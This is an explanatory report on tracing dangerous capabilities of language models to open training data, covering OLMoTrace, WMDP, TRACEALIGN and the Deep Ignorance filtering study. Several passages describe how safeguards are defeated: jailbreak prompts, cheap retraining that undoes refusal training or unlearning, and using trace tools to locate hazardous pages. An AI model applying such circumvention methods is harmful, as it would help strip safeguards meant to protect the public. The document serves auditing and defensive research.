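# Can auditors trace dangerous AI capabilities to their sources in open pretraining data?

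## What open training data is, and what it means to trace a capability to it

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and it gets its abilities from the text its developers train it on. That text, called the corpus, can contain trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of it comes from the public web, and the rest includes scientific papers, books and code. A corpus that large nearly always includes material its collectors would rather the model didn't learn from, such as abuse, malicious advice and information relevant to biological weapons.

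Training-data attribution methods connect something a model does to the text responsible for it. Using the full range of these methods requires the training corpus, which few developers publish. Outside auditors, such as regulators, safety institutes and academic groups, can therefore use the full range only on the few models released together with their training text.

### The stages of training

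Training runs in stages, and a dangerous ability can come from any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory.

In pretraining, the Olmo 3 models are trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. For each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, the direction and size of the change in the weights that would make the correct next tokens more likely, and then moves the weights a small step in that direction. Midtraining repeats the procedure on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The model is then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, so that it can handle long documents. The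 result is a base model, which continues any text it receives but does not yet behave like an assistant.

The model learns that behaviour in post-training. It first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones.

Midtraining uses less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, but the developers chose those tokens for their effect, and they come late in training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper on what attribution evidence can support, that the same data can have a different effect at a different stage. The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare for post-training, so an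 assistant-like habit in Olmo 3 may have started before post-training.

### Open weights without open data

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, all from Chinese developers, as open-weight, and Pythia, Olmo, SmolLM and Marin as fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because much but not all of their training data is released. Claude and GPT are available only through their developers' services.

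An auditor who has only a model's weights can query the model, examine its internal activations and train it further, but cannot search the original corpus or retrain the model with part of it removed. Developers of open-weight models often disclose little about their data beyond the number of tokens, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The law does not make developers release the data either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires only that they publish a summary of their training content.

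None of the strongest models has open training data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already reached, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. That model is free to download, but nobody outside its developer can inspect its training data.

Fully open models are weaker, though not far behind other models of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues compare their best model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size. Olmo scores higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5% to 67.3%). The GPQA result matters more for work on hazardous knowledge. An auditor who traces a capability in Olmo has traced a weaker version of the one that worries regulators, and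 must argue that the finding also applies to stronger models.

### Which models are fully open at the end of 2026

| Models | Parameters | Training text | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile | about 800 GB |
| Comma v0.1 (2025) | 7 billion | Common Pile v0.1 | 8 TB collected; 1 or 2 trillion tokens of training |
| Deep Ignorance suite (2025) | 6.9 billion | Web and other text, with and without filtering of biology | about 550 billion tokens |
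| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | Filtered web text in 1,811 languages, code, mathematics | 15 trillion tokens |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 | 9-trillion-token pool; mix of about 6 trillion |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Ai2's published data | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens of pretraining |

Pythia is the oldest of these and one of the most studied. The research group EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a collection the group had compiled in 2020. The Decoder reports that the Pile contains much copyrighted text. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, reports that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A model that scores this low gives an auditor very little knowledge to trace. Ai2's replacement for Pythia, Olmicro, consists of five small models that share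 one recipe, with 1,707 checkpoints.

The Pile also shows that an open corpus can stop being open. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) reports that copyright complaints led to takedowns of the dataset. The Common Pile avoids this problem by using only public-domain and openly licensed text, drawn from 30 sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues trained the two Comma models to show that such text is enough for a competitive model. However, choosing text by licence does not filter out hazardous content. The Common Pile includes openly licensed biomedical papers, and published research can contain dual-use knowledge (useful for both benefit and harm).

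Apertus comes from Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), which announced version 1.5 in July 2026. According to the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the new version continues training from the old one, adding 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Two choices by Hernández-Cano and colleagues affect any audit of the original models. They filtered toxic text from the corpus before training, and they used a modified training objective that suppresses word-for-word recall, even of passages repeated 128 times in training. A search for verbatim matches between a model's output and its corpus should therefore find fewer in Apertus than in an ordinary model, although training data shaped both.

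Unlike the rest, the Deep Ignorance suite was built as an experiment. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained its models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text to find out what the filtering removes from the model.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues publish both the pool of cleaned source text and the mix, the tokens they trained on. An auditor needs the mix because it can repeat some documents from the pool and leave out others. The pool is also useful because it contains candidate replacements for whatever the auditor wants to remove.

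### Hazardous knowledge and hazardous behaviour

"Dangerous capability" covers two things that can have different sources. Hazardous knowledge is information or skill that could help someone cause serious harm. Hazardous behaviour is a harmful tendency, such as complying with dangerous requests or volunteering malicious advice.

A model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, which is what most safety training aims for, or it may comply with a dangerous request but produce nonsense. Researchers measure knowledge by counting correct answers, and behaviour by counting how often the model does the harmful thing across many prompts, usually with a second language model, an LLM judge, scoring the replies. Refusal training leaves knowledge in the weights, where a determined user may still get at it, so a developer who finds the source of the knowledge would filter the corpus or attempt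 unlearning, the removal of specified knowledge from a finished model. Correcting harmful behaviour might require changing only a few thousand post-training examples.

### Measuring knowledge by proxy

Nobody can publish a test made of instructions for weapons, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for hazardous knowledge indirectly. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first release has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which a later revision cut to 3,668. Work on tracing hazardous knowledge usually measures it with the biology part, WMDP-Bio.

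Specialists first set out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge, but not about the hazardous knowledge itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the set against American export controls. The effort cost more than $200,000.

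The assumption is that someone who lacks the surrounding knowledge also lacks the sensitive core. Li and colleagues tested this by giving two models, before and after unlearning, 122 biology questions that reviewers had withheld as too sensitive. On the public biology questions, unlearning lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning.

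This is decent evidence that the public questions can substitute for more sensitive ones, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence about danger. With 122 questions, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way at the higher scores. More importantly, the withheld items are multiple-choice questions from the same project, so their agreement with the public set doesn't show whether a model could guide a person through laboratory work.

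Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help. They say a high score does not make a model unsafe, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate what a model knows, because picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it unprompted, and a model can sometimes eliminate the implausible options without knowing the subject. The questions are public, so they may also have ended up in later training data, which an auditor can check if the model is fully open.

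The proxy does not isolate hazardous knowledge either. Unlearning also sharply reduced scores on introductory virology, so a document that raises a WMDP-Bio score may just teach biology well.

### Three meanings of "source"

Suppose a model says that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, and an auditor wants to find the source of that answer. One candidate is a news report in the corpus that contains the model's exact sentence. Another is an encyclopedia entry that gives the fact in different words. A third is a document without which the model would have answered differently. This could be something less obvious, such as a long list of other countries and their capitals that taught the model how to answer such questions.

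People use "source" for a document that contains a given text, one that supports a claim, or one that influenced the model. The first is the easiest to find because it takes only a search, but a common phrase can occur in thousands of documents that made no difference to the model. Fact-checkers want the second, which shows that the corpus backs the claim. Matlin and colleagues call the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution and contrast it with contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped the model. They also note that earlier studies of fact tracing found influential examples that never state the fact in question.

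Only the contributive sense is useful to someone who wants to remove a hazardous capability, because deleting a page that contains a dangerous answer doesn't remove the capability if the model would have learned the answer from the rest of the corpus.

### Influence as a counterfactual

The contributive sense has an exact definition. Let z be a piece of training data and f any number one can measure on a finished model, such as its accuracy on WMDP-Bio or the share of harmful requests it complies with. Then:

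influence of z = average f(model trained without z) − average f(model trained with z)

If z teaches the model something that raises f, the influence is negative, because f falls when z is missing. (Many methods report the opposite sign.)

The averages are taken over many training runs because two runs on identical data give slightly different models. The starting weights and the order of the documents vary, and one document's effect is usually far smaller than the resulting variation. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a document raises it by a tenth of a point, a researcher would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error.

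Removal is only one counterfactual. Matlin and colleagues distinguish it from reweighting, which concerns how f responds to a very small change in the weight of z, and from replacing the whole data mixture. They warn that an estimate for one of these does not justify a conclusion about another. This matters in practice because gradient-based methods typically estimate the effect of small reweightings, while auditors usually want to know the effect of removal.

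Even a perfect removal score can mislead, and duplicates show why. Take two documents, A and B, and a model's accuracy on some set of questions under every combination of the two:

| | A and B identical | A and B overlap heavily | A and B each hold half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with neither | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy with only one of them | 50% | 48% | 30% |
| Accuracy with both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
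| Influence of A alone | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| Influence of B alone | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| Influence of the pair | −20 | −20 | −20 |

In the left-hand column, the model can learn everything from either copy, so each document scores zero, even though removing both causes a 20-point drop. In the right-hand column, the documents are useless apart, like a coded message and its key. Removing either one causes the full 20-point drop, so each scores 20 and the two scores add up to twice the real effect.

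The middle column is probably closest to real corpora. Developers remove exact copies, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, but a well-known scientific result still appears in the original paper, reviews, textbooks and lecture notes. The final mix may also repeat some documents on purpose. An auditor who scores these documents one at a time could find that none of them matters much, and so clear documents that together supply the whole capability. To avoid this, the auditor can remove related documents together and measure the effect of the group, which requires some idea beforehand of what belongs in it.

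### What an auditor needs to know about a trace

How useful a claimed trace is to an auditor depends on what the researchers traced, what unit of data they traced it to, how they checked the link, and what resources the work required.

A trace may start from a single sentence of output, a benchmark score or a rate of bad behaviour. A score must be clearly above chance before anyone can trace it, so hazardous knowledge can't be traced in many small models. The trace may lead back to a token, a document, a category of text or an entire training stage. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, for example, describes research that linked abilities to kinds of writing. The useful unit of data is one that somebody can act on, and Matlin and colleagues recommend matching the unit to the action. A broad category can contain documents whose effects cancel out.

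Studies differ most in how they check their results. Some researchers read the top-ranked documents and judge whether they look relevant, which yields only a hypothesis. The strongest check is to change the data, retrain the model and measure whether its behaviour changes. Unlearning takes less compute and can be used in place of retraining, but Matlin and colleagues point to evidence that suppressed knowledge can return after further training on unrelated facts, and that unlearning damages related knowledge. They treat unlearning as a way to screen candidates before a proper test.

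Researchers settle for less because of cost. Ettinger and colleagues put one complete training of Olmo 3 Think 32B at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million. The 1,600 runs needed to measure a single weak document would therefore cost $4.4 billion. Small models are far cheaper to train. Ai2 can pretrain the smallest Olmicro in about a day on one eight-processor machine, but 1,600 runs would still occupy that machine for more than four years. Researchers who retrain at all therefore remove thousands of documents at once and compare a handful of models.

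## OLMoTrace: finding a model's words in its training text

Searching a corpus takes far less computing power than retraining a model on a changed version of it. In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches its models' training data. A user asks one of the models a question, clicks a button below the answer, and within seconds sees which phrases of the answer occur word for word in that data, along with documents that contain them. Ai2 advertised the tool as providing "the data traces required for AI governance, auditing, and regulation".

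In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) warn readers not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the model's answer, or even as evidence for it. The tool only finds documents that contain a given text.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long, so OLMoTrace relies on a search engine called infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built on a suffix array. A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For a corpus that consists only of the sentence "the keeper fed the gulls at noon", the sorted list looks like this:

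| Position in the corpus | Text from that position on |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | at noon |
| 3 | fed the gulls at noon |
| 5 | gulls at noon |
| 2 | keeper fed the gulls at noon |
| 7 | noon |
| 4 | the gulls at noon |
| 1 | the keeper fed the gulls at noon |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, as with the two entries that begin with "the". To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it, which it can do by repeatedly halving the list. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 halvings.

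The index needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its entry in the sorted list. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. Counting a phrase's occurrences in it took less than 20 milliseconds on average, without the graphics processors that model training requires.

### From an answer to a list of documents

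Suppose a model trained on the seven-word corpus outputs "the old keeper fed the lions at noon". OLMoTrace finds the longest match that starts at each word of this output. For the third word, it looks up the rest of the output, "keeper fed the lions at noon", in the sorted list. The corpus doesn't contain this text, but the lookup finds where it would belong, just after "keeper fed the gulls at noon". One of the two entries next to that place always shares the longest possible opening with the text, so the program only has to compare the text with those two entries. Here the longest match is "keeper fed the".

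Repeating this from every word also yields "fed the", "at noon", "noon" and two matches of "the" alone. OLMoTrace drops any match inside a longer one, which leaves "the", "keeper fed the" and "at noon". In real answers, a match must also consist of whole words and not run past the end of a sentence or line.

Most of what remains at this point is uninteresting, so the next step keeps only the rarest matches. For each match, the program multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Say "the" makes up 5% of all words, "at" 0.5%, "fed" 0.005%, "noon" 0.002% and "keeper" 0.001%. Then:

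- "the" scores 0.05
- "at noon" scores 0.005 × 0.00002, or one in 10 million
- "keeper fed the" scores 0.00001 × 0.00005 × 0.05, or one in 40 billion

OLMoTrace limits the number of matches it keeps to 5% of the answer's length in tokens, rounded up. For an eight-word answer it would keep one match, "keeper fed the", and the user would see a document about gulls next to a sentence about lions.

For each match it keeps, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and snippets from the same document. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. Colours show whether each document's relevance is high, medium or low.

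Jiacheng Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of its models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and each trace took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk. For an answer of that length, the filter keeps 23 matches. In his doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), Liu reports that these matches average 10.4 tokens and gives the share of retrieved documents that came from each training stage. The table compares those shares with the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the largest model OLMoTrace covered at launch.

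| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of retrieved documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| Midtraining | 81 million | 34 billion | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 0.03% | 2.4% |

Post-training documents turn up about 70 times as often as expected from their share of the tokens, probably because they include answers written in the style the model learned to imitate. None of the retrieved documents came from the reinforcement learning data. During reinforcement learning, the model learned from its own answers, which are not in that dataset, so a text search cannot trace a habit the model picked up in that stage.

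### Which models it covers

At launch, OLMoTrace covered the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct and one model from OLMoE, a separate Ai2 family whose models use only some of their parameters for each token. Ai2 has since connected it to Olmo 3 in the Playground, its public chat website, and Ettinger and colleagues promote the Olmo 3 family as having "full traceability back to training data". Outsiders can also query infini-gram directly from their own programs. Its documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists indexes for the three launch models, the Pile and several other corpora, but none for Dolma 3, the corpus Olmo 3 was trained on.

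An auditor who wanted to run thousands of queries on Olmo 3's pretraining text might therefore have to build an index. At 7 bytes per token, an index of the 5.9 trillion tokens would need about 41 terabytes of disk. Building it would take one machine eight or nine days at the speed Liu, Min and colleagues reported. The same approach works for any model whose training data is available, and the core of OLMoTrace is open source.

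### Whether the documents are relevant

To check whether the retrieved documents were relevant, Liu and colleagues had a human expert score the top five for each of the 98 conversations, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). Documents counted as relevant if they scored at least 2, the score for a document on the right topic but in a slightly different context or too specific. They then had GPT-4o score the same documents. Its scores agreed fairly well with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), so they used it as the judge while adjusting the system's settings.

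| Version and judge | Average score, first document | Average score, top five | Relevant, first document | Relevant, top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version, human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 63.0% | 46.2% |
| Early version, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| Final version, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 63.3% | 55.1% |

In the final version, more than a third of the top-ranked documents are still not on the topic of the conversation. The improvement between versions is somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o both guided the changes and graded the result, and no human scored the final version. The scores also measure only whether a document is on topic, not whether the model learned anything from it.

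The results seem to be more useful when the corpus contains more about the subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, illustrates the method with a biography of Céline Dion. The matches include her birthplace and her 1988 Eurovision win, so they would lead a reader to pages about her. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly placed him at two AI companies. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about another man, and none of the highlighted documents looked relevant to him.

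The rarity filter may explain some of these results. It multiplies the frequencies of single tokens, so a stock phrase made of fairly uncommon words can still count as rare. Another of Willison's matches was a phrase about the "societal implications of technology", which is a cliché even though "societal" is not a common word.

### What a match proves

The index shows how many times a sequence of words occurs in the corpus, and where. A match proves that the words are in the corpus, but not that the model took them from there. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

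The intuition is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but less so for ten ordinary words. In their infini-gram paper, Liu, Min and colleagues took human-written documents that were not in the Pile's training text and checked how much of their wording occurred there anyway. For at least half of the tokens, the preceding six or more tokens also occurred in the same order in the Pile, even though people had written these passages without copying from it. OLMoTrace searches a corpus about 13 times as large and reports only an answer's rarest matches, so matches of around ten tokens would probably appear in human writing too. Running the tool on human-written answers to the same questions would show how many matches to expect by chance, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

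Common phrases have so many matches that a list of ten documents is nearly meaningless. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, one of the corpora that infini-gram has indexed. Removing ten documents that contain it would hardly affect what a model knows about the university.

Even a rare match may have played no part in the model's answer. In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues traced a step in a competition mathematics problem, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, to an identical line in the post-training data. The model may have memorised the line, or it may have learned the general formula from thousands of other examples and worked out the answer. The match doesn't show which happened, because the output would be the same either way. In experiments with TrackStar, a method that scores documents by their estimated influence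 on a model, influence scores and text search picked out different documents.

Exact search also misses sources whose wording differs from the answer's. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a standard measure of how well each ranked the true source. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. Ordinary paraphrase has the same effect, and a model that has learned a subject well is unlikely to repeat any one author's sentences.

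Translation removes almost all the word-for-word overlap between a model's output and its training text. A model can learn something from an English page and explain it in Spanish without reproducing any phrase from that page. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on moral judgments that OLMo 2 32B made in several languages, and found little overlap in any of them. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision itself, the part of the output that mattered most. Part of that gap must come from length, since a decision takes far fewer words than the reasoning behind it.

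An answer can also combine facts from several documents. For example, a model could answer that one small town lies north of another after learning each town's latitude from a different page, even if no page compares the two. In the same way, a model might assemble a dangerous answer from documents that are harmless individually. A search for the answer's phrases could return some of those documents, but would not show which ones the answer depended on.

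### TRACEALIGN and hazardous answers

The most direct attempt to use this kind of search on dangerous outputs is TRACEALIGN. Das, Jain and Chadha (2025) present it in *TRACE* as a way to trace unsafe answers to their root causes in the training corpus. They wrote 5,200 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, covering weapons, cybercrime, self-harm and medical misinformation, hate, and financial crime. In one illustration, OLMoTrace links an unsafe answer to clinical reports, health forums and question-and-answer datasets.

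For most of the work, Das and colleagues use a suffix array of their own that contains only text they had selected as unsafe. When part of an answer matches this index, they compute a "Belief Conflict Index", which they describe as a measure of conflict between the answer and the model's safety policy:

score = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the frequencies of the matched tokens in the training data. Of the three defences that use the score, one blocks answers that contain a high-scoring match, another penalises such matches during further training, and the third steers the model away from them as it writes. With all three in place, the share of prompts that produced unsafe answers from OLMo 2 fell from 41.8% to 6.2%.

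These results establish very little about where the unsafe answers came from. The index contained only unsafe text, so the search could not show whether a phrase also appears in textbooks or news reports. The paper's detailed example of a trace is hypothetical. It begins with "Suppose" and describes how the method would work rather than something a model did.

The score does not measure conflict with a policy either, since nothing in the formula refers to one. It is the rarity measure from OLMoTrace's filter on a logarithmic scale, and longer matches automatically score higher. With natural logarithms, even a token as common as "the" adds about 3. The threshold for refusal is 20, so almost any match of seven tokens exceeds it, whatever the words mean. (The paper's own worked calculation gives 57.5, but the frequencies it lists add up to about 64.)

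The fall in unsafe answers is evidence that the defences work, but not that the trace is right. A filter that blocks text resembling a collection of dangerous documents could reduce unsafe answers even if the model had never trained on that collection. Das and colleagues report similar gains on Llama 2, but Meta never published that model's training corpus, so nobody outside Meta can confirm that it contained the matched text. Establishing root causes would require removing documents from the pretraining data and training the model again, which none of the defences does.

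### What exact search is good for

The main argument for exact search is that it covers the entire corpus at a cost almost any auditor can afford. Retraining tests can cover only a few groups of documents that researchers already suspect. Influence functions are the classic gradient-based way to estimate a document's effect, but Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of tokens. Anyone can also repeat an exact search and get the same count, and a count of zero means that the exact phrase is not in the corpus.

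OLMoTrace chooses ten documents at random, so they can differ between runs, and its filter hides most matches. An auditor should therefore query the index directly. Infini-gram can also search for several terms that occur near each other, which catches some paraphrases. However, if one of the terms has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks only a sample by default, and according to its documentation, the search can return zero by mistake.

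Newer software has made the indexes smaller. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compress the index to 44% of the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine, and the collection later grew to 83 terabytes, according to Liu's thesis. Searches are slower. Short phrases take up to 0.4 seconds to count, and a 1,000-character passage took 25 seconds in one corpus. Auditors can download the indexes (infini-gram mini, *API Endpoint*) and search them without disclosing their queries to anyone.

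Exact search works best for checking whether a particular text is in the corpus. Xu and colleagues used it to search web text for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and labelled the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occurred in the corpus. Contamination reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. An auditor could do the same with WMDP-Bio before trusting a fully open model's score on it. Auditors can also use the method to check a developer's statement that it removed a known document, or to count the remaining copies.

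Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make problematic training text easier to find, and mention copyrighted, personal and toxic material. Hazardous technical information belongs on that list too, because malicious users can use the tool to get from a dangerous answer to a dangerous page just as auditors can.

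## Deep Ignorance: removing biology text and training again

Unlike a text search, retraining a model without certain documents can show what it learned from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the strongest test of this kind on hazardous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on an unfiltered corpus and the others on versions with most of the text on dual-use biology removed, and compared what the models knew.

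Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo its refusal training, so O'Brien and colleagues wanted one that had never learned the dangerous material. Comparing models trained with and without that material is also useful for tracing capabilities to their sources. All the models share an architecture and a training procedure, so if the filtered ones know less about hazardous biology, the removed documents are the likely reason.

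### How the filter chose documents

The unfiltered corpus has 500 billion tokens of English web text (about 410 million documents) for pretraining and 50 billion tokens for midtraining, which the paper calls annealing. Half of the midtraining text comes from the web, and the rest is mostly academic papers and instruction-following examples. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do fairly well on WMDP-Bio.

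To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as examples of hazard-related text for their unlearning experiments. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to search 15,231 of these papers for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, and then to remove terms unrelated to biological risk. They kept a remaining term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazard-related papers rather than in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

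A program then searched every training document for the terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the corpus. The rest went to a classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues had built by training ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier estimated the probability that a passage contains hazard-related knowledge, and rejected a document if any part of it scored above about 1%.

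The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents, about 43 million in total. The weak filter is identical in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The filtered models trained twice on a small part of the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal.

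O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% as many arithmetic operations as training (0.83% for the version that uses the classifier throughout). The share looks higher when measured in processor time. Filtering occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 processor-hours that one training run took. By either measure, retraining takes most of the computation. Each run would cost about $31,000 at $2 per processor-hour, the price implied by the published cost of Olmo 3. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000.

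### Scores with and without the biology text

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without reading the questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models that saw only the answer options each scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, leaving 868. They also made a completion version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The test program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts it for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

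| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
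| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

On the original test, with the guessable questions left in, the strong filter lowered the score from 52.8% to 39.9%.

Each row of the table is a single training run, so some of the differences between rows are due to chance. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, range from 47% to 54% across the filtered models, and that spread probably has nothing to do with biology. But hazardous knowledge dropped in all four filtered models, and on the completion version the drop is about five or six times the standard error due to the number of questions. General ability hardly changed. The largest loss on MMLU was 1.8 points, and the four-test average rose in three of the four filtered models.

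The two versions of the test give different estimates of how much knowledge is left. The filtered models score at or near chance on the completion version, but on multiple choice they keep between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The filter may have missed some of the relevant text, or the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

A failed experiment suggests that test-taking skill explains at least part of it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related papers so that their technical content was false, hoping that training on them would make the models more ignorant. Instead, the filtered models' scores often went up. Since false papers can't teach correct facts, they suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the answer options. For anyone tracing a WMDP-Bio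 score, this means that a document can raise the score without containing any correct answers.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so lack of practice with the format does not explain why the filtered models score lower.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or hidden

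A model can score badly on a test and still have the knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by comparing the filtered models with unfiltered ones that had gone through circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores even more than filtering did. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly brought the knowledge back in the circuit-broken models, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

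Deep Ignorance then trained the models on the hazard-related papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models did not quickly learn what they had missed because of the filtering, and they resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences.

This result also bears on where the knowledge came from. The papers used for the retraining include those from which specialists wrote the WMDP-Bio questions, so they contain many of the answers. If the unfiltered model's knowledge had come mainly from a few thousand such papers, two passes through them might have been expected to restore it. The knowledge may instead have come from a much wider range of text in the same field, since the 24,453 papers amount to less than 0.1% of the number of documents that the strong filter removed. But short, late training may also be a poor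 way to teach a model facts, in which case the slow recovery is weak evidence about the original source.

Resisting 10,000 steps of retraining is a modest defence. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more, and they expect obtaining good training text to be the real obstacle. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, are less sure that obtaining the text is much of an obstacle, and note that retraining attacks may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

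Filtering offers no protection when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The filtered models lacked the stored facts but could still read and apply a scientific text. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using the abstract, but no model withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training.

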